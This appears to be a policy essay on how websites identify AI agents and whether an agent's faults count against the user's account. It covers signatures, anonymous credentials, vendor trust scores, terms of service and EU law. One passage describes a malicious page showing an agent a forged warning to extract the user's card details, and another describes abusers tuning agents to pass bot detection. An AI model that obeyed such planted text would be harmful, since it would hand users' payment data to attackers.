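Schlesinger and colleagues, who work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, consider agents that act for a user. In one arrangement, the agent presents the user's credential, and the site can't tell from it whether the user or the agent is acting. If the agent breaks the rules, the moderator can downgrade the credential. The user would then bear the consequences, much as she does when a site marks her account, but the site wouldn't learn her name. In another arrangement, agents have separate anchors and credentials.

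*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, 2026) lists ACT as one way to build the credentials. Cloudflare has separately announced Private Access Control Tokens. A site that has good evidence that a visitor is a real person could issue these anonymous tokens for the visitor to use elsewhere. Cloudflare is developing them with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge, and Shopify supports the work. They have no release date, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*.

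### Choosing two out of three

In its April post, Cloudflare describes a trilemma: a system for controlling access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. Decentralised means that no central body decides who may take part. Accountable means that people who misbehave face consequences they can't escape by starting again. Each pair gives up something different:

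| Pair | What it gives up | Cloudflare's example |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | Accountability, because a blocked visitor can return under a new account | Most of the web today |
| Decentralised and accountable | Anonymity, because the visitor has to register and a third party learns where they go | "Log in with" buttons |
| Anonymous and accountable | Decentralisation, because someone has to set and enforce rules | No widely used system for visitors |

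The certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser are a partial precedent for the last row. Browser makers and certificate companies enforce rules on the sites and on one another, but nothing similar exists for visitors. Cloudflare insists that the open web has to stay decentralised. Under its own trilemma, a decentralised web must choose between anonymity and accountability, yet Cloudflare hopes anonymous credentials can provide both.

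If a single issuer gives every person exactly one credential, the password guesser loses his credits at the bank and can't get more. He stays anonymous and still faces consequences, but the issuer decides who can use the web. Current designs lean in this direction because, with both ARC and ACT, the issuer and the site need the same secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at sites behind Cloudflare. Versions that anyone could check are possible but less efficient.

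MoLE allows the bank to trust more than one anchor. If it trusts ten and the man has an account with each, he can collect ten endorsements and start afresh ten times, even if the bank accepts each endorsement only once. The bank can't tell that the endorsements all belong to him, because the system is designed to hide this. It could drop the anchors that vouch for people too easily, but every anchor it drops leaves more power with the remaining ones and makes users easier to trace.

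A site can block an anonymous user only while it is handling one of that user's requests. If a bank realises the next morning that yesterday's logins were an attack, it cannot find the credential behind them. ACT helps if the suspicious requests used up credits at the time, but not if they looked harmless. The IETF draft on anonymous bot authentication, which uses ARC, gives sites even less control, since it supports limits on individual users but not lists of banned users or audits of past behaviour.

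Anonymous credentials therefore ease the trilemma but don't resolve it. They work well for a site that wants to stop anyone from sending too many requests, because a few fresh starts do little harm and the site never needs to know who was responsible, but they work badly for a bank investigating a theft or a shop that receives a chargeback six weeks after a purchase. Both would still need the agent's operator to search its logs.

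### The privacy objection

User identifiers would solve more of the bank's problem than anonymous credentials, but they bring back the profiling risk that led Meunier and Major to prefer keys that aren't tied to one person. A debt adviser, a clinic and a recruiter that received the same identifier could match their records on that user. In October 2025, Cloudflare itself argued against using Web Bot Auth to identify individual users because of the "unacceptable privacy risk".

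Cloudflare's later products are hard to reconcile with that position. In August 2026, it announced that each of its accounts would get a unique web address as a stable identity. Users will be able to extend this identity to particular agents so that any business can see who authorised a request. This is optional, but users will have little choice if the shops they need start to require it.

One reply is that an identifier can differ from site to site. Hashed User IDs already do, and an operator could likewise give each customer a separate identifier for every site. The bank could then block one client permanently without learning anything about his visits to the bookshop. This answers much of the objection as it applies to sites, but not to the companies in the middle. The operator would still know every site its customer visits, and Cloudflare computes the hashed identifiers for all the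 sites that use them. SpruceID, which sells identity software, warns that a provider that knows the user, the agent and every action builds a highly concentrated record of people's lives.

Supporters of Trusted Agent Delegation can also point to its four levels of user identification. An agent that reads a restaurant menu needs no user identifier, while one that opens a bank account might need a unique one. However, the site chooses the level, and requesting an extra identifier is little trouble for the site and may help it with advertising. In April, Cloudflare raised a similar concern about anonymous credentials, warning that once infrastructure exists for proving things about people, it can be used to demand proof. A site might start by asking for evidence that a visitor has solved a puzzle and end up admitting only people with recent devices or with an Apple or Google account.

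Cloudflare responds that such barriers already exist. Sites collect fingerprints without telling anyone, block people who use VPNs, and may soon require an account to read anything. A request for a specific proof is at least visible, and a browser or agent can refuse it for the user. This is a good argument for anonymous credentials but a weaker one for persistent identifiers, because a site that receives an identifier has no obligation to stop collecting fingerprints.

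Cloudflare suggests testing any new scheme by asking whether anyone in the world could build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. A scheme could easily fail this test for the woman who runs her own grocery agent. She is her own operator, so a shop learns almost nothing from an identifier she issues herself. A shop would probably trust an account-level identifier from her only if a third party vouched for her.

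For most purposes, an identifier limited to one site seems the best compromise. It lets the site block or trust one customer, and it keeps sites from pooling their data on that customer. The case for a universal identifier is convincing only for a few high-risk actions, such as opening a bank account, where people already have to prove who they are.

### Which user, outside payments

Outside payments, premise 2 depends mainly on whether the user logs in. If an agent logs in to someone's account, the site knows which account it is using, and a Hashed User ID lets the site's security provider act on that account alone. The login shows that the agent had the password or another way in, but not that the account holder sent it. Without a login, a site that receives a signed request from a shared agent usually can't tell one user from another. Trusted Agent Delegation would change that, but it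 is still a proposal. Anonymous credentials would let the site limit a user without learning who they are.

Sites are less able to establish the second half of the premise, what the user permitted. Despite the name, Trusted Agent Delegation's four levels describe who the user is, not what they asked for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed filling this gap by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. Most sites have nothing comparable to the spending limit in an agentic token. When the seller complains about the 20 messages, the marketplace can't establish whether the user asked for all of them, asked for one, or didn't know about any.

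## Whether a separate agent score protects the user's account

Even if the marketplace finds out that its customer asked for one message and the agent sent 20 by mistake, it still has to decide where to record the other 19. Web Bot Auth leaves that choice to each site. Premise 3 holds only if the site keeps the agent's faults separate from the user's standing.

When an agent logs in, the site gives it a session cookie, a piece of text that the agent sends back with every request to identify the account. A signed request from a logged-in agent therefore identifies both the user's account, through the cookie, and the operator, through the signature. The site can verify the signature, accept the request, and still count the messages against the account, because its spam rules have always counted messages per account and will continue to unless someone at the site rewrites them.

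### Terms that make the account holder answerable

Many platforms' terms of service let them hold the user responsible. Amazon's customers agree to "accept responsibility for all activities that occur under your account or password", according to a September 2026 record by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. The clause covers activity by an agent, just as it covers activity by a relative who borrows the password.

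Other companies now mention agents explicitly. StockX, a resale marketplace, revised its terms in July 2026 so that "you" includes AI tools and "buy-for-me agents", according to ConductAtlas' *Extension of Terms to AI Agents, Bots, and Automated Tools*. The same clause makes users responsible for whatever these tools do and for all other activity on their accounts. The marketplace terms of GitHub, which hosts software code, include a similar rule for products that customers connect to their accounts.

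At the American retailer Target, customers must first give an agent permission to use their account. The agent may then sign in, fill carts, and place or return orders, according to EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*. TechSpot reports that Target treats the agent's purchases as "transactions authorized by you". ConductAtlas' *User Must Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) quotes terms that also require customers to review what the agent does and promptly report anything unauthorised. This duty is reasonable for someone who buys one item a month, but less so for someone whose agent places orders overnight.

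Vercel, a web hosting company, is more open about its reasons. Under its June 2026 terms, customers are responsible for any outside tool they give access to their account, including the costs it runs up. Vercel's *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) explains that the company can't determine afterwards which actions a customer knew about. This is a strong argument for such terms, because the customer chose the tool, decided what it could do and can disconnect it, while the site receives only the requests. If customers could escape responsibility by blaming an agent, dishonest ones would blame agents for their own actions.

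By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group cited in *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent* (Street, 2026), argues that blaming users for everything ignores that agents can act independently and go wrong. It proposes combining company liability, incentives for safer practices and compensation for people who suffer losses.

Responsibility under a contract is different from account standing, though. A shop could make a customer pay for an agent's mistaken order and still leave her account in good standing. The terms don't require a site to add strikes to the account, but they make it hard for the user to object if it does.

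Amazon's separate rules for agents tie the user's account more closely to the agent's behavior. An agent must put its name in the User-Agent string, must not imitate human typing, and must not solve CAPTCHAs. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* interprets the terms as allowing Amazon to close the accounts of users who permit agents that break these rules. Few users know what User-Agent string their agent sends, so they could lose an account over a violation they didn't know about.

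### Whom people would blame

People were more inclined to blame the AI company in the SEON poll and in surveys by Signicat (reported by Biometric Update), Forrester, and Riskified (reported by MarTech Series, with the sample size from Vaughn).

| Firm behind the survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SEON, which sells fraud prevention | 2,026 adults in the United States | 65% would hold the company behind the agent responsible for fraud |
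| Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to shops | 2,000 shoppers in the United States and Britain | 50.8% think AI platforms should be responsible for unauthorised purchases |
| Forrester, a research firm | Consumers in the United States, Britain and Canada | 44% would hold the AI "answer engine" responsible for a problem with a shopping task |
| Signicat, which sells identity checks | 4,050 consumers in Europe | 43% would blame the AI provider for a failed application to a financial company |

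The questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Three of the four firms also sell products to businesses that worry about fraud or identity, and the questions concern fraud, purchases and applications rather than suspended accounts. Even so, many people who use agents probably don't expect the responsibility that sites' terms assign to them.

### The same mistakes in three kinds of ledger

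In this invented example, a site adds penalty points to an account for suspicious behaviour and suspends it at 100. One customer already has 60 points from a disputed payment and some forgotten passwords. She starts using an agent with a software fault that makes it resubmit a form when a page loads slowly. Each retry adds one point, the agent makes 15 retries a day, and points don't expire.

| How the site keeps its records | What happens | Who loses access |
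|---|---|---|
| No signature, one ledger per account | Her account reaches 105 points on day 3 | She loses her account |
| Valid signature, one ledger per account | Her account reaches 105 points on day 3 | She loses her account, though the site can find out afterwards which agent sent the requests |
| A separate ledger for each agent | Her account stays at 60, but seven customers with the same problem take the agent to 105 on day 1 | All the agent's users lose it at this site |
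| A separate ledger for each pair of user and agent | Her account stays at 60, and the pair reaches 105 on day 7 | She loses this agent at this site |

If the site keeps one score per account, her total rises from 60 to 75, 90 and then 105, whether or not the agent signs its requests. The signature helps only after she complains, when the site can search its logs, find that 45 of the 105 points came from the agent, and restore her account. By then she has lost access to her orders and any money in the account.

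Keeping a separate score for each agent protects the user's account but puts the agent's other users at risk. If seven customers each have 15 retries in a day, the agent collects 105 points and the site blocks it for everyone, including people whose pages loaded perfectly. A popular agent therefore reaches a fixed limit sooner than an obscure one with the same fault.

The site could instead count faults as a share of the agent's requests. If the agent sends 10,000 requests a day and 105 are retries, its fault rate is about 1%, which the site might tolerate. But this penalises small agents. If the grocery agent the woman runs herself has the same software fault, 15 of its 60 requests on a busy day are retries, or 25%. A share also makes abuse harder to spot, because 15 fraudulent requests among 10,000 are only 0.15%.

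A separate ledger for each pair of account and agent limits the damage best. After day 7, the customer in the example can still shop by hand or with another agent, and people whose agents caused no trouble are unaffected. But an abuser could collect 105 points with each of five agents, 525 in all, without any of them counting against his own account. A site that uses pairs needs a rule for when faults start to count against the account.

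A site that tracks each pair of agent and account can use those records to judge whether the user or the agent is at fault. If the site has cut off five agents on one account, and all five behave well on other accounts, the user is probably the cause. If it has cut off one agent on 40 accounts, and those users have no trouble with other agents, the agent is probably at fault. A site that keeps only one total per account can't make either comparison.

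To keep such a ledger, the site has to recognise both the agent and the user. It can identify the agent by its key address and the user by a login, perhaps through Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs. For visitors who don't log in, the site would need an identifier from the operator, as Trusted Agent Delegation proposes.

### Trust scores that companies already sell

Some security companies sell scores that resemble the ledger for each agent. DataDome, which protects sites from bots, gives each AI agent that visits a customer's site a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to send legitimate traffic. DataDome's *Agent Trust Score* describes three inputs:

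- **Identification strength** is how securely DataDome can confirm which agent it is.
- **Behavioural intent** is the proportion of legitimate to fraudulent activity, both on that customer's site and across DataDome's network.
- **Reputation** is how well known the agent is worldwide, which affects how much confidence DataDome has in the score.

DataDome's *Getting Started* lists only two inputs to the score, identification strength and fraud history. Web Bot Auth signatures, official IP lists and reverse DNS count as strong identification. For agents that offer none of these, DataDome uses fingerprinting and rates its confidence in the result.

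A DataDome post on its approach says sites can use the score to give agents with high trust easy access to sensitive pages, monitor those with medium trust more closely, and limit those with low trust to public pages or block them entirely. The score's documentation doesn't give the cutoffs between these groups. According to DataDome's *Access Control*, the company automatically applies a recommended policy to each known agent, based on the agent's trust and its relevance to the business, and expects most customers to need no further setup. A site can override the policy, for instance to let an agent buy things but not open new accounts.

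HUMAN Security, a competitor, rates agents' trust level as High, Medium or Low. Its *About Agent Trust Levels* lists five inputs: evidence of abuse or of bypassing controls, cryptographic identity, how easily others can impersonate the agent, whether it behaves consistently, and "discoverability patterns". Every agent starts at Medium and usually stays there if it declares its identity without a cryptographic signature. An agent that signs every request can reach High, but HUMAN may lower its level if it keeps behaving maliciously. HUMAN rates agents Low if they don't reliably declare themselves, have a record of abuse, or lack "market adoption".

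The levels determine what each agent may do by default. HUMAN Security's *Manage AI agent permissions* lists separate permissions for reading pages, engaging with other users, opening an account, logging in, changing account details and checking out, plus a limit on requests per minute. Site administrators can change any of these settings. If the marketplace had denied the agent permission to engage with other users, the 20 messages would not have reached the seller, and the marketplace would have had nothing to record against the customer.

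Both companies show their ratings to the site's staff in a dashboard. HUMAN also publishes advice for operators who want a higher level, such as keeping identity signals consistent and contacting HUMAN once they have set up cryptographic verification. The advice doesn't help an individual user much, because she can't change how her agent identifies itself.

Some of DataDome's features come closer to a ledger for each pair of user and agent. DataDome's *AI Agent Detection* describes a verified shopping agent that browses normally, then starts rapidly testing payment methods. DataDome says it would block that session and leave the agent's other sessions alone. Sites that also use its Account Protect product can see which accounts have recently used an agent, and DataDome's *Intent-based Protection* describes analysing behaviour by both session and user. A site could use this information to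 work out whether a user or an agent is causing trouble, but it could also use it to treat every account that has used a distrusted agent as suspicious.

These products control what an agent may do on a site. Their documentation contains no instruction to keep an agent's faults from counting against the user's account, so a site could buy either product and leave its suspension rules unchanged.

### The case against another score

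Adding a separate agent score makes a website more likely to wrongly stop an honest user, unless the new score replaces or overrides an older check. Her request already has a bot score, and her account has its own history. The agent score is another check that can stop her. If two checks each wrongly stop 2 out of 100 honest visits and their errors are unrelated, together they stop almost 4.

The score is also hard for her to understand or challenge, because she doesn't know how DataDome weighs its inputs or what threshold a particular shop sets. *Evaluating AI Agent Trust* (Guhathakurta, 2026), HUMAN's introduction to its levels, warns that agents rated Medium can produce false negatives and those rated Low can produce false positives, in which legitimate activity looks suspicious. DataDome says the false positive rate of its detection engine is below 0.01%. That is very low if accurate,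 but the company processed 17.7 billion requests from AI agents in the second quarter of 2026. If nearly all were legitimate and the same rate applied to them, up to about 1.8 million could have been wrongly flagged.

Some of the inputs have little to do with honesty. HUMAN advises operators to show "responsible request-to-conversion behavior", which means that an agent's visits should lead to enough purchases or otherwise benefit the site. An agent that compares headphones at 30 shops and buys from one has served the customer well, but the other 29 shops handled its requests without making a sale. If such visits lower the agent's level, the customer could face more restrictions because her agent compared many shops.

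A score for the whole agent also makes her access depend on how other customers behave. As with Ezra's clients, one customer's fraud can lead sites to restrict the agent for everyone. DataDome's session blocking would reduce this harm if it catches the fraud before the agent's score falls.

A customer can't take a good record with her from one site to another. DataDome calculates a separate score for each site, so an agent may have high trust at one shop and low trust at another. DataDome also considers behaviour elsewhere on its network, so an agent's fraud record can count against it at a new shop, but the customer can't ask that shop to count her own five years of prompt payments elsewhere. At a site that uses HUMAN, the agent has a different rating. If the customer changes agents, she also loses any trust a site had built up in her and the old agent as a pair. Separate scores do protect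 her in one respect, because a mistake at one shop is less likely to make her lose access at the next.

These criticisms apply to the current products, but not all of them are arguments against keeping separate records for agents. Account scores are often just as opaque and as hard to move between sites. Dependence on strangers' behavior is more specific to agent scores, and keeping a record for each pair of user and agent would remove most of it.

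### Why fair blame needs a separate record

Defenders of separate records can reply that a site can't blame the right party if it never recorded who did what. In the invented example, suppose the operator discovers the software fault a month later and tells the site. If the site recorded the agent with each point, it can remove the agent's 45 points and return the account to 60, but if it has only the total of 105, it can't tell which points to remove. The operator could also use the record to show that the problem began with a particular software update.

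An agent's record also has to contain only that agent's requests. According to DataDome, nearly 2.4% of requests sent under the name of Perplexity's crawler, PerplexityBot, were fake. Guhathakurta reports that 5.7% of self-identified AI crawler and scraper traffic was spoofed. If a site relied on the name in the User-Agent string, it would blame honest operators for what impostors did, and the honest operators' users could lose access. A site that checks signatures can keep the fake requests out of the operator's record.

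This is a good reply to the claim that a new score is useless, but it shows only that separate records are necessary, not that they are sufficient, because a site can count the same fault in both. In the example, the customer's account would then reach 105 on day 3, and the agent, with seven such users, would reach 105 on day 1. She would lose the agent first, and could also lose the account if the agent had already sent enough retries. For her account to be safer, the site has to enter the agent's faults in the agent's record or the pair's record instead of hers, at least until there is evidence that she caused them.

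Sites have some reason to penalize the agent rather than the account. A shop that suspends a good customer because of a software fault loses her future orders, but it loses much less if it blocks only the agent. Investigating takes time, though, and the shop may find it cheaper to suspend the account and wait for a complaint. A bank that suspects someone has stolen a password has good reason to freeze the account at once, even if an agent later turns out to be responsible. Premise 3 should therefore mean only that a temporary freeze doesn't become a permanent mark against the customer once the site has evidence that she wasn't at fault.

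Sites could meet that standard with signatures, logins and products they can already buy, but there is no evidence that they do. The terms at Amazon, StockX, Target and Vercel assign responsibility to the account holder, and neither DataDome nor HUMAN promises that a separate agent score will protect the account. Premise 3 is possible, but users can't rely on it until sites commit to keeping the agent's score separate from the account's standing.

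## What users can learn about their standing

In the invented example, the customer whose agent resubmits forms starts with 60 points and gains 15 a day. She loses her account on the third day, when she reaches 100, without having seen a warning. Premise 4 holds only if she or her agent learns of the danger in time to act. Since each retry adds one point, she has to find out before the 40th retry.

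### Who learns what

The site gets most of the new information about agents, the operator gets some, and the user gets very little. Cloudflare's account dashboard, for instance, is for security teams, not the people whose accounts they investigate.

| Scheme | What the site learns | What the operator learns | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The address of the agent's keys | An error code, if the site sends one | Nothing directly |
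| Cloudflare's signed agents and site tools | Each agent's requests, pages and errors | Whether its agent is on the list | Whether the agent is on the list |
| Visa and Mastercard | An identifier for the customer and, in some cases, the intended purchase | Whether the payment went through | Whether the payment went through |
| Hashed User IDs | The devices, locations and IP addresses an account has used | Nothing | Nothing |
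| Trusted Agent Delegation (proposed) | An identifier for the user, at the level the site chooses | The site's reports of misuse | Whatever the operator passes on |
| Anonymous Credit Tokens (proposed) | Whether enough credit remains | The balance, if it runs the agent | The balance, if the agent shows it |
| DataDome's and HUMAN's trust ratings | The agent's score or level | General advice on how to improve | Nothing about the account |

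Anonymous Credit Tokens are unusual because the agent can see its own balance, so it can stop guessing when a failed login uses up a lot of credit. But the balance only limits how much the agent can do at that site, and doesn't show what the site has recorded against the user's account.

An agent's operator can spot trouble more easily than a user can. If a site suddenly refuses requests from 5,000 of the operator's customers, the operator can see the pattern because it sees more than the single failed request visible to each customer. Web Bot Auth doesn't require the operator to tell customers about the problem, and an operator whose own software caused it has a reason not to.

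### Signals that reach an agent during a task

A website answers each request with a status code, a three-digit number that shows whether the request succeeded. Meunier and Major describe three codes that a site may use when something is wrong with a signature:

- **400 (Bad Request)** means that the site couldn't make sense of the signature headers.
- **403 (Forbidden)**, with a header called Accept-Signature, asks an agent that didn't sign its request to do so. The site can also ask for particular contents, such as a nonce.
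- **429 (Too Many Requests)**, with a request for a new signature, means that the agent has used a signature or nonce more often than the site allows.

An agent can respond to all of these codes by correcting its headers or signing again. But each code concerns a single request and can't show the state of an account or how close it is to a limit, so a customer with 10 points and a customer with 99 would get the same reply.

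Sites also use 403 and 429 for many other purposes, which makes them harder to interpret. A 403 may mean that the page is private, that the site blocks this agent, or that it has suspended the account. If 300 people share an agent, one of them may get a 429 because of requests from the other 299. A site can add a Retry-After header with the required wait time. This helps the agent stay within the rate limit, but the agent could wait 30 seconds, resubmit the form and add another point to the account.

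The agent may get no signal. In the example, the site could accept every resubmitted form and reply with 200, the code for success, while a separate fraud system counts the retries. The task would appear to the agent to be going well until the login stopped working.

### A score that account holders can see

Amazon already shows some of its account holders how close they are to losing their accounts. Its Account Health Rating for sellers runs from 0 to 1,000. Amazon's *Maintain a good Account Health Rating during the holiday season* explains that the rating depends on how many unresolved problems an account has, how severe they are and how badly they affect customers. Each violation has one of four severity levels: critical, high, medium or low. SellerSprite's *Amazon Account Health Rating (AHR) in 2026*, a guide from a company that sells tools to sellers, gives the current bands:

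| Rating | Status |
|---|---|
| 200 to 1,000 | Healthy |
| 100 to 199 | At risk of deactivation |
| 0 to 99 | Unhealthy, and Amazon may deactivate the account |

Amazon sellers see their Account Health Rating on a dashboard in near real time, according to Seller Labs' *How Amazon Account Health Rating (AHR) Works* (2026). Each rating applies to one store, such as Amazon's Canadian site. Amazon's *Your Account Health Rating questions answered* reassures sellers that they don't need a perfect 1,000 and can keep a healthy rating despite non-critical violations if they deal with them quickly.

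Amazon's *Protect your account from deactivation with Account Health Assurance* gives a second threshold. Professional sellers qualify for this programme if they keep a rating of at least 250 for six months, with no more than 10 days below it, and give an emergency contact number. If a problem would otherwise lead to deactivation, they can keep selling while they resolve it with Amazon's help. A seller at 260 therefore knows that she is 10 points above the rating required for this protection and 160 above the level at which her account is at high risk.

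An agent that manages her listings could check the same dashboard before it changes 500 of them. But the rating covers only selling accounts, so it doesn't help a shopper whose agent misbehaves. It also measures compliance with selling policies, which Amazon can explain without revealing how it detects bots.

### Why sites keep thresholds secret

Sites have good reason to hide their limits, because abusers who know a limit can stay just below it. If the man with 300 stolen card numbers knew that a shop allows three failed payments per account per hour, he could open 10 accounts, test 30 cards an hour and finish in 10 hours without exceeding the limit.

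But he could also discover the limit by sacrificing one account. He would submit failed payments until the shop blocked it, count them, and stay below that number on the other nine. An honest customer usually has only one account, with her orders and perhaps her money in it, so she can't risk the same test. Keeping a simple limit secret therefore hurts her more than him.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a site combines many signals. If an agent could read an exact score after every click, an abuser could keep adjusting the agent's typing speed, checking the score each time, until the agent passed for a person. Sites can prevent this by withholding the signals they use to detect automation while still telling users what conduct they penalise, such as repeated form submissions, failed payments or unwanted messages. They could also report a broad score range once a day instead of an exact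 score after every request.

This distinction matters especially for agents that sign their requests, because the signature already identifies them as automated. If such an agent resubmits a form 20 times, its user needs to know that, but not how the site detects hidden bots. Information about the resubmissions gives an abuser little help, and the agent's operator could use it to fix the fault.

Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, researchers at the University of Amsterdam, considered a similar question in a dispute between the social network X and one of its users. Their opinion on the right of access to personal data, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, describes the risk that people would get around moderation systems as limited. A bank's fraud checks may well deserve more secrecy than a social network's moderation.

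### Reasons for a restriction under EU law

In the European Union, the *Digital Services Act* (2022) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU gives users rights to explanations and complaints. Article 17 covers hosting services, which store information that users provide. They must give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend or close an account, stop payments to it, or make its posts less visible. Article 20 requires online platforms, other than small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Staff must supervise the answer, so software alone can't reject the complaint.

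A service must give reasons only when it acts because information from the user is illegal or breaks its terms, according to the text of Article 17 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. If the marketplace suspends an account over the 20 messages to a seller, the article probably applies, because the user's account provided the messages. It is harder to apply when a site objects to how quickly an agent loaded pages or how often it resubmitted a form. The article also covers only hosting services, which may exclude a bank or a shop that sells only its own goods.

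The statement also comes too late to prevent the penalty. A service has to send it by the time the restriction takes effect but doesn't have to report the points that accumulated beforehand, so an account could reach 99 out of 100 without triggering Article 17.

A separate EU regulation gives better protection to businesses that sell to consumers through a platform. The platform must generally give them reasons 30 days before it ends its service to them, with some exceptions, such as for repeated violations. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that EU governments now want to repeal parts of that regulation.

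### Access to the data behind a score

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, even if it hasn't penalized them. The customer could ask before she starts the agent and discover that she already has 60 points. The company normally has a month to answer, however, and her agent uses up the remaining 40 points in three days. An agent could send such requests for her regularly, but the company may refuse requests that are excessively repetitive.

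A full answer can take much longer than a month. In October 2023, X restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account after he posted about a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material. He found out when other users told him they couldn't find his account, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. He asked X for his data that month and considered its November reply inadequate. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* reports that X's lawyers confirmed in January 2024 that his posts had triggered the restriction, which X had since reversed.

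That July, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X to explain the automated process and disclose its "reputation scores", labels and log of moderation actions on Mekić's account. A day later, in his case under the Digital Services Act, the same court declined to order a statement of reasons because X had already provided the information, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. X appealed against the disclosure order, but in April 2026 the court of appeal upheld full access, and X faced a fine of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. By then Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

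X had cited trade secrets when it blacked out large parts of its moderation notes. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) concludes from the judgment that trade secrets don't give companies an unlimited right to refuse access. The case is encouraging for users who want to see a hidden score, but Mekić needed two and a half years to win it.

### Two rulings on automated scores

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions in some circumstances, for instance when a contract requires it, but they must then let people ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

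In two rulings, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how this applies to scores. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

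The CJEU (2023) rejected that argument. It held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, and a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The German court that referred the case had pointed out that if the score weren't a decision, neither company would have to explain it, because the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA calculated it and SCHUFA wouldn't count as the decision-maker.

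The same gap can arise when a security company scores visitors and a site suspends accounts based on the score. Under the ruling, the score itself might then count as a decision. But unlike SCHUFA, which decided for itself how to use people's data, the security company might process data only on the site's instructions, in which case the user would have to ask the site.

In the second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU set out what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she couldn't afford it. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula wouldn't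 be enough, but an Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data about her would have changed the result.

In such an explanation, the site might tell the customer with the faulty agent that it would not have suspended her account if the agent had resubmitted fewer than 40 forms. This would effectively reveal the threshold. If the site claimed the threshold was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh both sides' interests and decide how much she could see.

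### Whether a score about an agent is covered

Both rulings concerned scores about people, and neither involved an AI agent. The GDPR covers information about identified or identifiable people, so whether it applies to an agent's score probably depends on how closely the score relates to one user:

| Record | Would the user have a right to see it? |
|---|---|
| Points on a person's account | Yes, in principle, including points that an agent caused |
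| A record for one person and one agent | Probably, because it describes what happened on that person's account |
| A score for an agent with a million users | Probably not, because it describes a company's software |
| A score for an agent that only one person uses | Probably, if the site can link the agent to that person |

The third row leaves a gap. If a shop blocks a popular agent with a low score, each customer loses access because of a score that isn't about her. She could argue that applying the score to her account was an automated decision about her, but she would also have to show that it affected her significantly. Losing one shopping agent at one shop probably wouldn't meet that test, but losing a bank account or the account she earns her living from might. Neither ruling covers these questions. A firm that uses an agent has even less protection, because the GDPR protects people's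 data, not companies'.

The rules may also change for identifiers such as Cloudflare's Hashed User IDs. In October 2026, EU governments proposed a new article on data with codes in place of names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A shop that knows its account holders would still have to answer their requests, while a company that received only the codes might not.

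The law firm describes the proposal as a clarification, but critics see it as a much larger change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports their warning that user IDs would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The proposal isn't law yet. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

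### A report that an agent could read

None of these legal routes would reliably reach the customer before the third day, but a warning from the site could. If the site sent one at 80 points, it would arrive after 20 retries, early on the second day. She would have another 20 retries, or more than a day at the agent's usual rate, to switch the agent off. To be useful to both her and the agent, the report would need roughly these parts:

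| Part | In the example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Account and agent | Her account and the agent's key address | She may use several agents |
| Total and limit | 80 out of 100 | She can see how much room is left |
| Source of the points | 60 from her, 20 from the agent | The site has to state whom it blames |
| Recent acts | Each repeated form, with its time and the nonce of the request | The operator can find the requests in its logs |
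| Expiry | Points don't expire | Waiting won't help |
| Remedy | Stop the retries, or contest the points by a certain date | The agent can stop at once, and she can complain |

The site should sign the report. Otherwise, a malicious page could show the agent a false warning and tell it to "save" the account by entering the user's card details. Websites can sign their replies with HTTP Message Signatures, just as agents can sign their requests, and Meunier and Major already recommend signing the replies that deliver an operator's keys. The site should also notify the user directly, since a faulty agent might ignore the warning. To protect users' privacy, the operator should receive only the part of the report about its agent.

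Web Bot Auth doesn't define a report like this. The misuse reports in Trusted Agent Delegation cover part of it, but they seem to be complaints sent to the operator after the event rather than a running total for the user. Even without a standard, a site could give its customers a page like the one Amazon gives its sellers and let their agents open it.

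## Whether agents gain by identifying themselves

A site can warn a customer about her agent only if it recognises the agent, and a signature is the most reliable way to recognise one. Signing is voluntary, and an operator that signs makes it equally easy for every site to admit its agent or block it. Premise 5, that enough agents identify themselves for any of this to matter, therefore depends on whether operators expect sites to admit their agents or block them.

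### When signing pays

In this invented example, an operator's customers send its agent to 100 shops, once each. If the agent doesn't sign, the shops' bot defences block 30 of the visits. If it signs, shops that welcome signed agents always admit it, and shops that ban agents always block it because the signature identifies it. The rest ignore signatures, so they still block 30% of its visits.

| Shops that welcome signed agents | Shops that ban agents | Shops that ignore signatures | Successful visits without a signature | Successful visits with a signature |
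|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 71 |
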